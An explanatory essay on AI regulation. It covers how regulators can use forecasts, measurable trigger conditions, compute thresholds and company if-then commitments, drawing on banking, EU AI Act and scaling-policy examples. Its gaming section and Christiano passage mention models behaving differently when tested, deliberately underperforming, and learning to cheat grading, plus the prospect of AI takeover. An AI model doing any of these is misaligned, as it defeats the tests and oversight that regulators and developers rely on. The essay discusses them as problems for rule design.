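A rule based on a hypothetical scenario protects only against the dangers included in that scenario. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test assumed that interest rates would fall, as they usually do in a recession. Rates rose sharply instead, and in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet in the tests, collapsed after its bonds lost value. Banks have also objected that they cannot check the Fed's calculations. They sued in December 2024 over its unpublished models, and in 2025 the Fed proposed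 to publish them for comment.

An AI regulator could borrow the method by requiring a developer to show that its safeguards would hold against skilled attackers who spent a month trying to get past them. The regulator would not first have to estimate how likely such an attack is. Officials would still have to decide how skilled the assumed attackers are, and the developer could fairly ask them to explain that decision.

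### How American courts treat predictions

American agencies often have to defend their predictions in court. The leading case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would have no significant effect on the environment, although no permanent storage site existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. It held that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential". The commission had admitted that it was uncertain and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in its calculation. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent storage site for used fuel from commercial reactors, so nobody has been able to check the prediction.

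Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, describes this deference as resting on agencies' greater competence in scientific and technical matters. It is separate from courts' former practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which the Supreme Court ended in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what a law means, but they still review agencies' factual findings, policy choices and use of discretion deferentially, as CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) explains.

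Later cases support that reading. Soon after *Loper Bright*, the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld EPA's emissions limit for ethylene oxide. Foley Hoag's *Some Evidence that Deference to Agency Technical Decisions May Survive Loper-Bright* describes the ruling as a sign that courts would still defer to agencies' technical judgments. The Supreme Court reaffirmed *Baltimore Gas* in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts should first decide the law separately, without deference, and then leave alone any agency decision that is "reasonable and reasonably explained".

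Critics worry that agencies will present legal or political choices as science to win deference. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron “Science Charade”* argues that agencies have a real incentive to do this. Agencies that want to deregulate have the same incentive. *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025) describes how EPA proposed in 2025 to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, relying partly on a handful of scientists the energy secretary had chosen.

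If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a court would probably decide for itself what "adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk means, but give considerable weight to the Commerce Department's prediction about a particular model, as long as the department explained it. The court could still reject a prediction that rested on contradictory assumptions, as one did in striking down the SEC's rule on shareholders' candidates.

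### A forecast about AI and epidemics

The most relevant forecast for AI rules so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities. The results below are the experts' medians.

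| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario. They would save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.85% × 100,000), a figure an official could use directly in the break-even formula.

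Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that had timed its safeguards to the experts' dates would have been about five years late.

The probabilities are hard to check, because a 2028 without an epidemic would be consistent with both 0.3% and 1.5%. Conditional forecasts also don't establish cause, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates with an election. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue afterwards, so a forecast that the economy will be weak if the opposition wins does not show that the opposition would weaken it. Similarly, the experts imagining a model that matched virologists by early 2026 may also have imagined rapid AI progress in general, which could explain part of the rise to 1.5%.

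Forecasters made the opposite mistake about novices, overestimating what they could do with a model. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial of 153 novices came out, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off with a prediction of 40%, and superforecasters were closest with 16%.

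The results changed their estimates of epidemic risk only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI, against 5% without. A regulator can use that answer to decide which experiment to fund and roughly how much weight to give its result.

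### Which way forecasts of AI progress have erred

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also takes part in the institute's forecasting panel, did the newest scoring in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, for example, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's AI agents solved one in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

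Older forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters' Brier score on that question is 0.95, close to the worst possible. In spring 2026 the institute asked for predictions of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

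Todd's comparison probably exaggerates the error somewhat, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. People who expected fast progress did well on some questions but not others. The 421 people in the 2025 survey, most of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2040, predicted a score of 40% on the FrontierMath test, and the best model got 40.7%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about technology threefold.

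A few forecasts have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, includes dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. At 75%, something the scenario placed a year ahead would arrive after 16 months. Regulators could reasonably treat the experts' dates as late and the scenario's as early, and prepare for dates in between.

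Regulators could also start by extending the current trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a simple formula that continued existing trends, though combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. AI systems now forecast ordinary questions as well as the best people, but Alexander reports that they remain weaker on conditional questions and have underestimated AI progress. A good record on technical questions also doesn't carry over to everything else. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions about AI and finds that the technical ones held up while the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

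### The dispute over catastrophe probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept forecasting as an academic exercise but reject it as a basis for policy on human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents, but nothing like an AI takeover has happened. An astronomer can work out the risk of a catastrophic asteroid from physics and thousands of smaller impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. The third way is to rely on judgment, but forecasters' judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

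Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record cannot settle who is right about rare events, because scoring barely penalizes exaggerated estimates of them. Someone who gives 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million adds only 0.0001 to their Brier score when it doesn't happen, which is 1/250 of the gap between superforecasters and the public. They imagine one forecaster who knows every probability exactly and another who also knows them but never gives an estimate below 1%. Ranking the two correctly with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts if they answered different questions and something like 100,000 if they answered the same ones, but the 2022 tournament had 172.

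They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. The logarithmic score, which some forecasting sites use, penalizes giving too low a probability to something that happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. This last point is only partly right, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the range. If someone thinks the chance lies between one in a million and 1%, and considers each tenfold step equally likely, the average is about 0.1%. That average is also the number to use in the break-even formula.

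Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had called the risk "negligible", a word that readers will interpret differently. She also values watching how estimates change. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. She adds that people who disagree about extinction may agree on what would worry them, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that cut off America's electricity for a day.

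Hickman's last point is her best, because it replaces an argument nobody can settle with events officials can watch for. Her suggestion that we trust people who have been right about AI's pace is weaker, because forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no particular probability of extinction is reliable enough to justify a burdensome restriction, such as a ban on publishing model weights. But this doesn't justify delaying every rule. Nobody can show whether the chance is 10% or one in a million, and a cheap testing requirement may be worth its cost at most probabilities in between. The California report similarly counted well-grounded predictions as evidence.

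The same test applies to a warning from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. His warning has a date but no probability and no agreed definition of a takeover. Hickman prefers numbers partly because people read such phrases very differently, and she cites a survey that asked 23 NATO officers what each one meant. If no takeover happens by November 2029, that won't prove Christiano wrong, since a high risk may still mean less than 50%.

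Christiano knows the technology well, so his judgment deserves attention, but his reasons are more useful to officials. He fears that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for being helpful, and that models are learning to cheat the grading. Developers can measure how often their models cheat, and forecasters can predict next year's rate and be scored on their accuracy.

### Choosing what a forecast can support

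A regulator could use forecasts in five steps.

1. Write questions that an outsider could settle, including some that will settle within a year.
2. Put them to people who disagree, and publish the range of answers alongside the median and a simple continuation of the trend.
3. Score the early answers, and adjust the later ones for any consistent error.
4. Check whether the whole range lies above or below the break-even probability for the proposed rule.
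5. Decide what other evidence the rule needs, using the table below.

| Decision | Can a forecast carry it alone? | Measured evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research, hire testers, draft a rule | Yes, even a disputed one | None |
| Require tests and reports | Yes, if most of the range is above break-even | None at first |
| Require expensive safeguards | No | Tests showing the dangerous ability, or a well-understood way that the harm occurs |
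| Delay or block one model | No | Tests of that model and its safeguards |
| Ban a type of model for years | No | The same for several models, and evidence that milder measures fail |
| Drop a rule because the danger is far off | No | Recent tests of the best models |

The Montreal Protocol and the bank stress tests imposed large costs, but chemists had already measured how chlorine destroys ozone, and regulators had already seen banks fail. The table's last row is included because forecasters have often expected AI abilities to arrive later than they did.

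Under this procedure, the 2025 epidemic forecast would have justified requiring developers to run the virology test on every new model. The test costs little compared with the harm, and o3's result that April would have given officials test evidence for safeguards and for screening orders of genetic material. The trial with novices would then have been a reason not to go as far as stopping models from answering biology questions altogether. Christiano's warning could support the first two rows today, but blocking a model would require test results from that model.

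## Writing trigger conditions into rules

Forecasters often misjudge by years when an AI ability will arrive. Legislators can avoid relying on a predicted date by writing a trigger into the law. A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that starts, tightens or ends a rule. Legislators still have to decide what evidence will be enough, but they can do so before anyone knows which company will meet the condition first.

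### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a legislature expects AI models to become able to run long cyberattacks without human help. It wants outside experts to test such models before release, but only once the danger is close. The trigger in its law needs seven parts.

| Part | Example | Problem if the law omits it |
|---|---|---|
| What the trigger measures | The longest software project a model can complete, in hours of an expert's time | Officials and companies argue about what "advanced" means |
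| Who measures it | A government testing institute, four times a year | Developers grade their own models |
| The level | 1,000 hours | The trigger could fire at any time or never |
| What follows | Outside experts must test each new model before release | The debate about the remedy begins only after the danger appears |
| How quickly | After 18 months | Companies cannot plan, or keep asking for more time |
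| Who may override it | The minister, for up to six months, with published reasons | A faulty measurement binds everyone, or ministers quietly ignore a correct one |
| What switches it off | Two yearly reviews in a row that find no added risk | The rule outlives its purpose |

### Four legal forms

The main legal forms differ in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Form | If nobody acts | Example |
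|---|---|---|
| A statute that applies itself | The rule applies | The computation threshold in California's SB 53 |
| A presumption that the company can rebut | The rule applies | The EU AI Act's computation threshold |
| A power delegated to a regulator | The old rule stays | The European Commission's power to change that threshold |
| An expiry date | The rule ends | ESMA's three-month bans on financial products |

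A statute that takes effect automatically once a condition is met is hard to evade but also hard to correct. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. In 1977, after a Canadian study linked very high doses of saccharin to bladder tumours in rats, the FDA proposed banning it. The clause had no override, so Congress had to pass another law to suspend the ban and require a warning label instead. The clause also became stricter without any amendment, because chemists learned to detect far smaller traces of carcinogens.

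A trigger written as a presumption moves the burden of persuasion from the regulator to the company. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as testing and incident reports. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless it persuades the Commission. Below the threshold, the Commission has to show that a model poses systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of business users.

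The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Article 97 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), limits this power. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. The Commission holds the power for five years from August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it at any time. The process is quick by EU standards, but it starts only if the Commission proposes a change.

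When a rule has an expiry date, its supporters have to make the case for keeping it. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years and ordered a study of the effects. The researchers reported in 2004 that it was too early to judge the effect on gun crime, and the ban lapsed that September. A permanent ban would have stayed in place after the same finding. An expiry date therefore works best when the law also ensures that someone collects the evidence in time and the period is long enough for the rule to show results.

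### How early a trigger must fire

If a rule takes 18 months to take effect, its trigger has to be met at least 18 months before anyone needs the protection. Models will improve during that time, so the trigger must be set below the dangerous level of capability.

Let *L* be the level at which protection is needed, *T* the number of months the rule takes to apply, and *d* the number of months in which the measured capability doubles. If the trigger fires at level *c*, capability will have reached *c* × 2^(*T*/*d*) when the rule applies. Setting this equal to *L* gives

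*c* = *L* × 2^(−*T*/*d*)

With *T* = 18 and *d* = 6, capability doubles three times during the wait, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. In the cyberattack example, that is 125 hours instead of 1,000.

Published estimates of the doubling time differ from the convenient figure of six months. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. With a 4.3-month doubling time, the trigger falls to about one eighteenth of the dangerous level, or 55 hours.

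| Months until the rule applies | Trigger if capability doubles every 7 months | Every 6 months | Every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 168 hours | 125 hours | 55 hours |
| 12 | 305 hours | 250 hours | 145 hours |
| 6 | 552 hours | 500 hours | 380 hours |

If the legislature sets the trigger at 125 hours and capability doubles every 4.3 months, models will reach 1,000 hours after about 13 months. The rule will take effect five months late, when models can already complete projects of nearly 2,300 hours. If capability doubles every seven months instead, the rule will take effect three months early. If the harm would be much larger than the cost of three months of unnecessary testing, legislators should assume the faster pace.

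Regulators should also count delays in testing and publication. An institute that tests every three months and publishes two months later may report a result up to five months after a model reached the level. Adding those five months to the 18 months lowers the trigger from 55 hours to about 25.

A model that can complete a 55-hour project may be harmless, so a trigger this low could start the countdown unnecessarily, on the assumption that capability will keep growing. The doubling time is a forecast, so a trigger reduces the need for forecasting but doesn't remove it. Legislators can limit the harm from a mistake by making the first stage cheap, for example by requiring the government to hire testers, and by stopping the countdown if capability has not doubled after nine months.

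A better way to raise the trigger is to shorten the wait before the rule applies. If the legislature writes the testing rules in advance and the institute has its staff ready, that wait might be six months or less. The trigger could then be set at 380 hours, where the evidence of danger would be much stronger.

The formula needs a scale on which doubling makes sense, such as hours or FLOP. A test score of 60% cannot double. For abilities measured in percentages, such as solving laboratory problems, a legislature could set the trigger at an easier test that models have tended to pass much earlier than the harder one.

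### What bank regulators learned from their trigger

Since the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators have used a numerical guide of this kind for the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up when lending grows too fast and can use when losses arrive. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, set out the method in its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010).

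The guide starts with total lending to households and businesses as a percentage of a country's annual output, or GDP. The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between this ratio and its long-term trend. If lending is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points. The guide suggests no buffer for a gap of up to 2 points and the full 2.5% of risk-weighted assets from 10 points. In between, it rises in a straight line:

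buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore gives 1.25%.

Authorities should give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the capital buffer, so they have time to raise the money, but a cut applies immediately because banks in trouble need the capital at once. The Basel Committee recommends that authorities decide on the buffer at least every quarter, partly so that increases take effect before a crisis begins.

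The evidence on the credit-to-GDP gap is mixed. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements compared possible indicators across 36 countries and found that the gap was the best signal of growing risk, but that others, such as the interest rates investors charge banks, were better signals of when to release the capital buffer. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl of the Federal Reserve examined the data American officials would have had at the time. They found that later revisions to the gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because a long-term trend is hard to estimate at the most recent end of the data. A trigger that looks accurate in historical data may therefore be much less accurate when officials have to use it.

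The Basel Committee never intended authorities to follow the measure automatically. Its current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), still warns that the measure "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". Authorities have often departed from it. By the end of 2019 more than a dozen European countries had announced buffers above zero, in most cases while the measure implied a buffer of zero. The Bank of England, for example, raised Britain's buffer to 1% in 2018 although lending was far below its trend.

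The pandemic vindicated that use of judgement. Output collapsed in spring 2020, which pushed up the ratio of lending to GDP, so a mechanical rule would have made many countries raise capital requirements just as businesses needed loans. The 2010 guidance had warned against following a gap that rose only because GDP had fallen. The Bank of England cut its buffer to zero in March 2020, which let banks draw on capital they would not have had if the Bank had followed the guide in 2018.

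Judgement also lets officials do nothing. In early 2016 China's gap was about 30 points, three times the level that calls for a full buffer. China did not set up its buffer until 2020, and then set it at zero. No general banking crisis followed, but several of the country's largest property developers defaulted from 2021.

The Basel Committee now accepts a "positive neutral" capital buffer, which authorities keep above zero even when they see no unusual risk. This gives banks capital to draw on after a sudden shock that no indicator predicted. A similar approach for AI would keep testers employed and reporting duties in force all the time, and use the trigger only for heavier duties.

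### Compute thresholds

The best-known triggers in AI law measure training computation. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while the FRONTIER Act and the state laws in California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, a rule took 18 months to apply and computation doubled every six months, the formula would put the trigger at 1.25 × 10²⁵, close to the EU's threshold. Legislators did not choose the numbers this way, but the example shows that different thresholds could reflect different views about timing as well as danger.

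Training computation is a useful trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts, others can check it without access to the finished model, and the model's behavior cannot conceal it. But it has become a worse guide to ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American reasoning models on many tests. Epoch AI estimated that training R1's base model took about a third as much computation as the EU's threshold.

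According to another estimate by Epoch AI researchers, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a developer would need only about one twenty-third as much after three years. To keep catching models as able as those at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, the EU would have had to lower its threshold to about 4 × 10²³ by 2026, which would cover many small developers. The AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make a given amount of computation more dangerous. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes that computation affordable for more companies that the extra duties were never meant for.

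Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A legislature worried about a particular ability, such as help with weapons, should lower it over time, while one that wants to watch only the most advanced developers should raise it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend stating the desired outcome first and providing a way to replace the measure as well as update the number. California's law only partly does this. Each year from 2027, a state department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

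Casper and colleagues accept that computation and cost can be poor proxies for risk, and would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before a substantive rule relied on them. But they argue that these may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well. Their distinction suggests using computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which models to restrict. A badly placed threshold would then put a harmless model through a round of tests but would not block its release.

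### The EU's attempt to tie duties to standards

In 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on whether the rules were ready. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, education and biometric identification, and a year later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write those standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

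The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start only after the Commission had confirmed that enough support was available, such as standards or official guidelines. The duties would then apply to listed uses after six months and to regulated products after 12. If the Commission never confirmed this, they would apply anyway, on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

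The proposal gave the decision to the Commission but set no measurable threshold, such as how many standards would be enough. The Commission would also have been judging its own work, since it writes the guidelines. The final dates limited the effect of these weaknesses. For the listed uses, a confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have changed nothing, because the six months would have ended after the final date.

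Industry and consumer groups disagreed about the trigger. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates tied to standards and official guidance. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready. The technology lobby CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates, while the consumer organisation BEUC worried about any delay. An open-ended link to standards would have been risky, because companies help to write the standards and some would have gained from finishing late. In a reply to an EU advisory committee, the European Commission (2026) insisted that the postponement be limited in time, so that central rules would not "remain inapplicable for an indefinite period".

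Parliament replaced the trigger with fixed dates. Its committees backed the change by 101 votes to 9, citing "predictability and legal certainty" (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*), and the full chamber agreed in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The final law, which passed in June by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), made the Commission's two latest possible dates the fixed start dates. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to start.

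The fixed dates probably did not delay the duties much longer than the trigger would have. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, so the Commission could hardly have confirmed that everything was ready. But if the work speeds up, the duties now cannot start early, and if it slows down, companies have a precedent for asking for another postponement. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the real problem is that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not change.

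The sixteen-month delay also means that more recruitment tools may never have to meet the requirements. Under the European Union's amended law, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and developers may keep selling new copies of it. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

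Niestadt gives the Commission's estimate that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so it published no estimate of how much the delay would harm job applicants or students rejected by faulty systems. Delaying rules also requires evidence, and here most of the figures covered the effects on businesses.

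### Gaming, test behaviour and ignored alarms

Companies sometimes stay just below a threshold to avoid the duties it triggers. French firms face many extra duties once they have 50 employees, and economists have found a cluster of firms just below that size. An AI developer could likewise stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid a 10²⁶ threshold. That would do little harm by itself, because a model trained with 1% less computation is hardly less able, but the developer could then improve the model in ways that are harder to count. The state laws therefore include later fine-tuning in the total. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Modifications can remove safeguards with little computation, so some dangerous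 ones will fall below that limit.

Tests can be gamed in a different way. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and researchers discovered the problem by measuring exhaust while the cars were being driven. AI models that can tell a test from real use might also behave differently when tested, even if nobody intended it, and so delay any trigger that depends on their scores.

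Regulators can make a trigger harder to evade by using several measurements, such as computation, test scores and evidence from real use, and letting any one of them fire it. If each of the three has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model and the misses are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But false alarms also add up. If each has a 5% chance of firing on a harmless model, at least one will do so about 14% of the time. A single measurement should therefore lead to closer testing, and a restriction should require more evidence. A mismatch between measurements is also useful evidence. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP scores like a much smaller one, the regulator should ask whether it deliberately underperformed.

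Even an accurate trigger is useless if officials ignore it. After American regulators let many failing savings banks stay open in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 that limits regulators' discretion. Once a bank's tangible equity, roughly its shareholders' money, falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must generally close it or take it over within 90 days. They can choose another course only if they document why it would work better. Officials therefore have to explain inaction, which China's government never had to do when its credit gap passed 10 points.

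The law still depends on a measure that is often slow to reflect problems. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements comfortably until the week it collapsed in 2023, because the rules let it leave most of the losses on its bonds out of the calculation. An AI law could copy the 1991 approach by making the stated consequence automatic unless an official publishes reasons against it within, say, 30 days. It should also let officials act before the trigger condition is met when other evidence is strong, so that a model scoring just below the threshold is not assumed to be safe.

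## If-then commitments and what happened when their conditions were met

In an if-then commitment, an AI company promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, the company will have specified protections in place or stop work. Companies wrote these commitments before any legislature wrote a rule triggered by what a model can do. Since 2025, several companies have built models that met their conditions, or came so close that the companies couldn't rule it out, so we can now compare what they promised with what they did.

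### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024). He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise a malicious person on making a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. He calls the capability that sets off a commitment a tripwire. In this example, the tripwire might be giving such a person more than a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A company with such a model could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get the advice. It could store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A company that could not meet both conditions should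 not release or keep the model.

Suppose one official expects such a model in two years and another doubts it will exist in twenty. Karnofsky argues that both can accept the commitment, because the first expects it to bring safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little more than some tests. This is an advantage, but the officials still have to decide which test result counts and what happens if the result is unclear, and by then a company will have a finished model that it wants to sell.

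*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six tripwires. Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon, would need difficult safeguards, and would carry either a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of one costing more than $100 billion. He considered fraud a poor candidate because banks could improve their defences after the first cases.

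| Tripwire capability | What companies later did about it |
|---|---|
| Advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 without being sure that their models had it |
| Helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind | Anthropic added a threshold in 2025 and revised it in 2026 |
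| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 |
| Greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations | Google reported an early warning for cyber misuse in 2025 |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | OpenAI decided in 2026 that a model had reached its highest cyber level |
| Automating AI research or greatly speeding it up | Anthropic replaced its threshold in February 2026 and has revised the new one twice |

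Most company tests in 2024, such as exam questions about biology, were much easier than the dangerous task itself. Karnofsky therefore suggested adding "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Once a model passes, no practical test can show that it is harmless, so he argued that the company should assume it may well have the dangerous capability and act accordingly.

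### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories, and promised to pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. That version let the company release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 listed "critical capability levels" but left Google to choose safeguards case by case.

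At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to the text Karnofsky reproduces, they promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they had chosen them and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds. Governments would advise on the thresholds "as appropriate", but the companies would set them, and the promises carried no penalty. By March 2026 twelve companies had adopted such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

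### Three decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Since October 2024 it had also required itself to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the next threshold.

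In one trial of Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those using the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. Anthropic had considered anything up to 2.8 times acceptable and anything above five times a significant added risk. The result was just inside the acceptable range, but the groups were small, and the company decided it could not rule out the danger. It added filters that block dangerous answers as the model writes them, and tightened its controls against theft of the model's weights. The filters covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most customers could use the model as before.

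OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company's threshold for "High" capability in biology was meaningful help to a novice in causing severe harm. Its tests were mainly questions about laboratory work and assessments by experts. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold, but treated it as High as a precaution. It added monitors that screen conversations about biology, trained the model to refuse more requests, and had outside experts try to defeat the safeguards.

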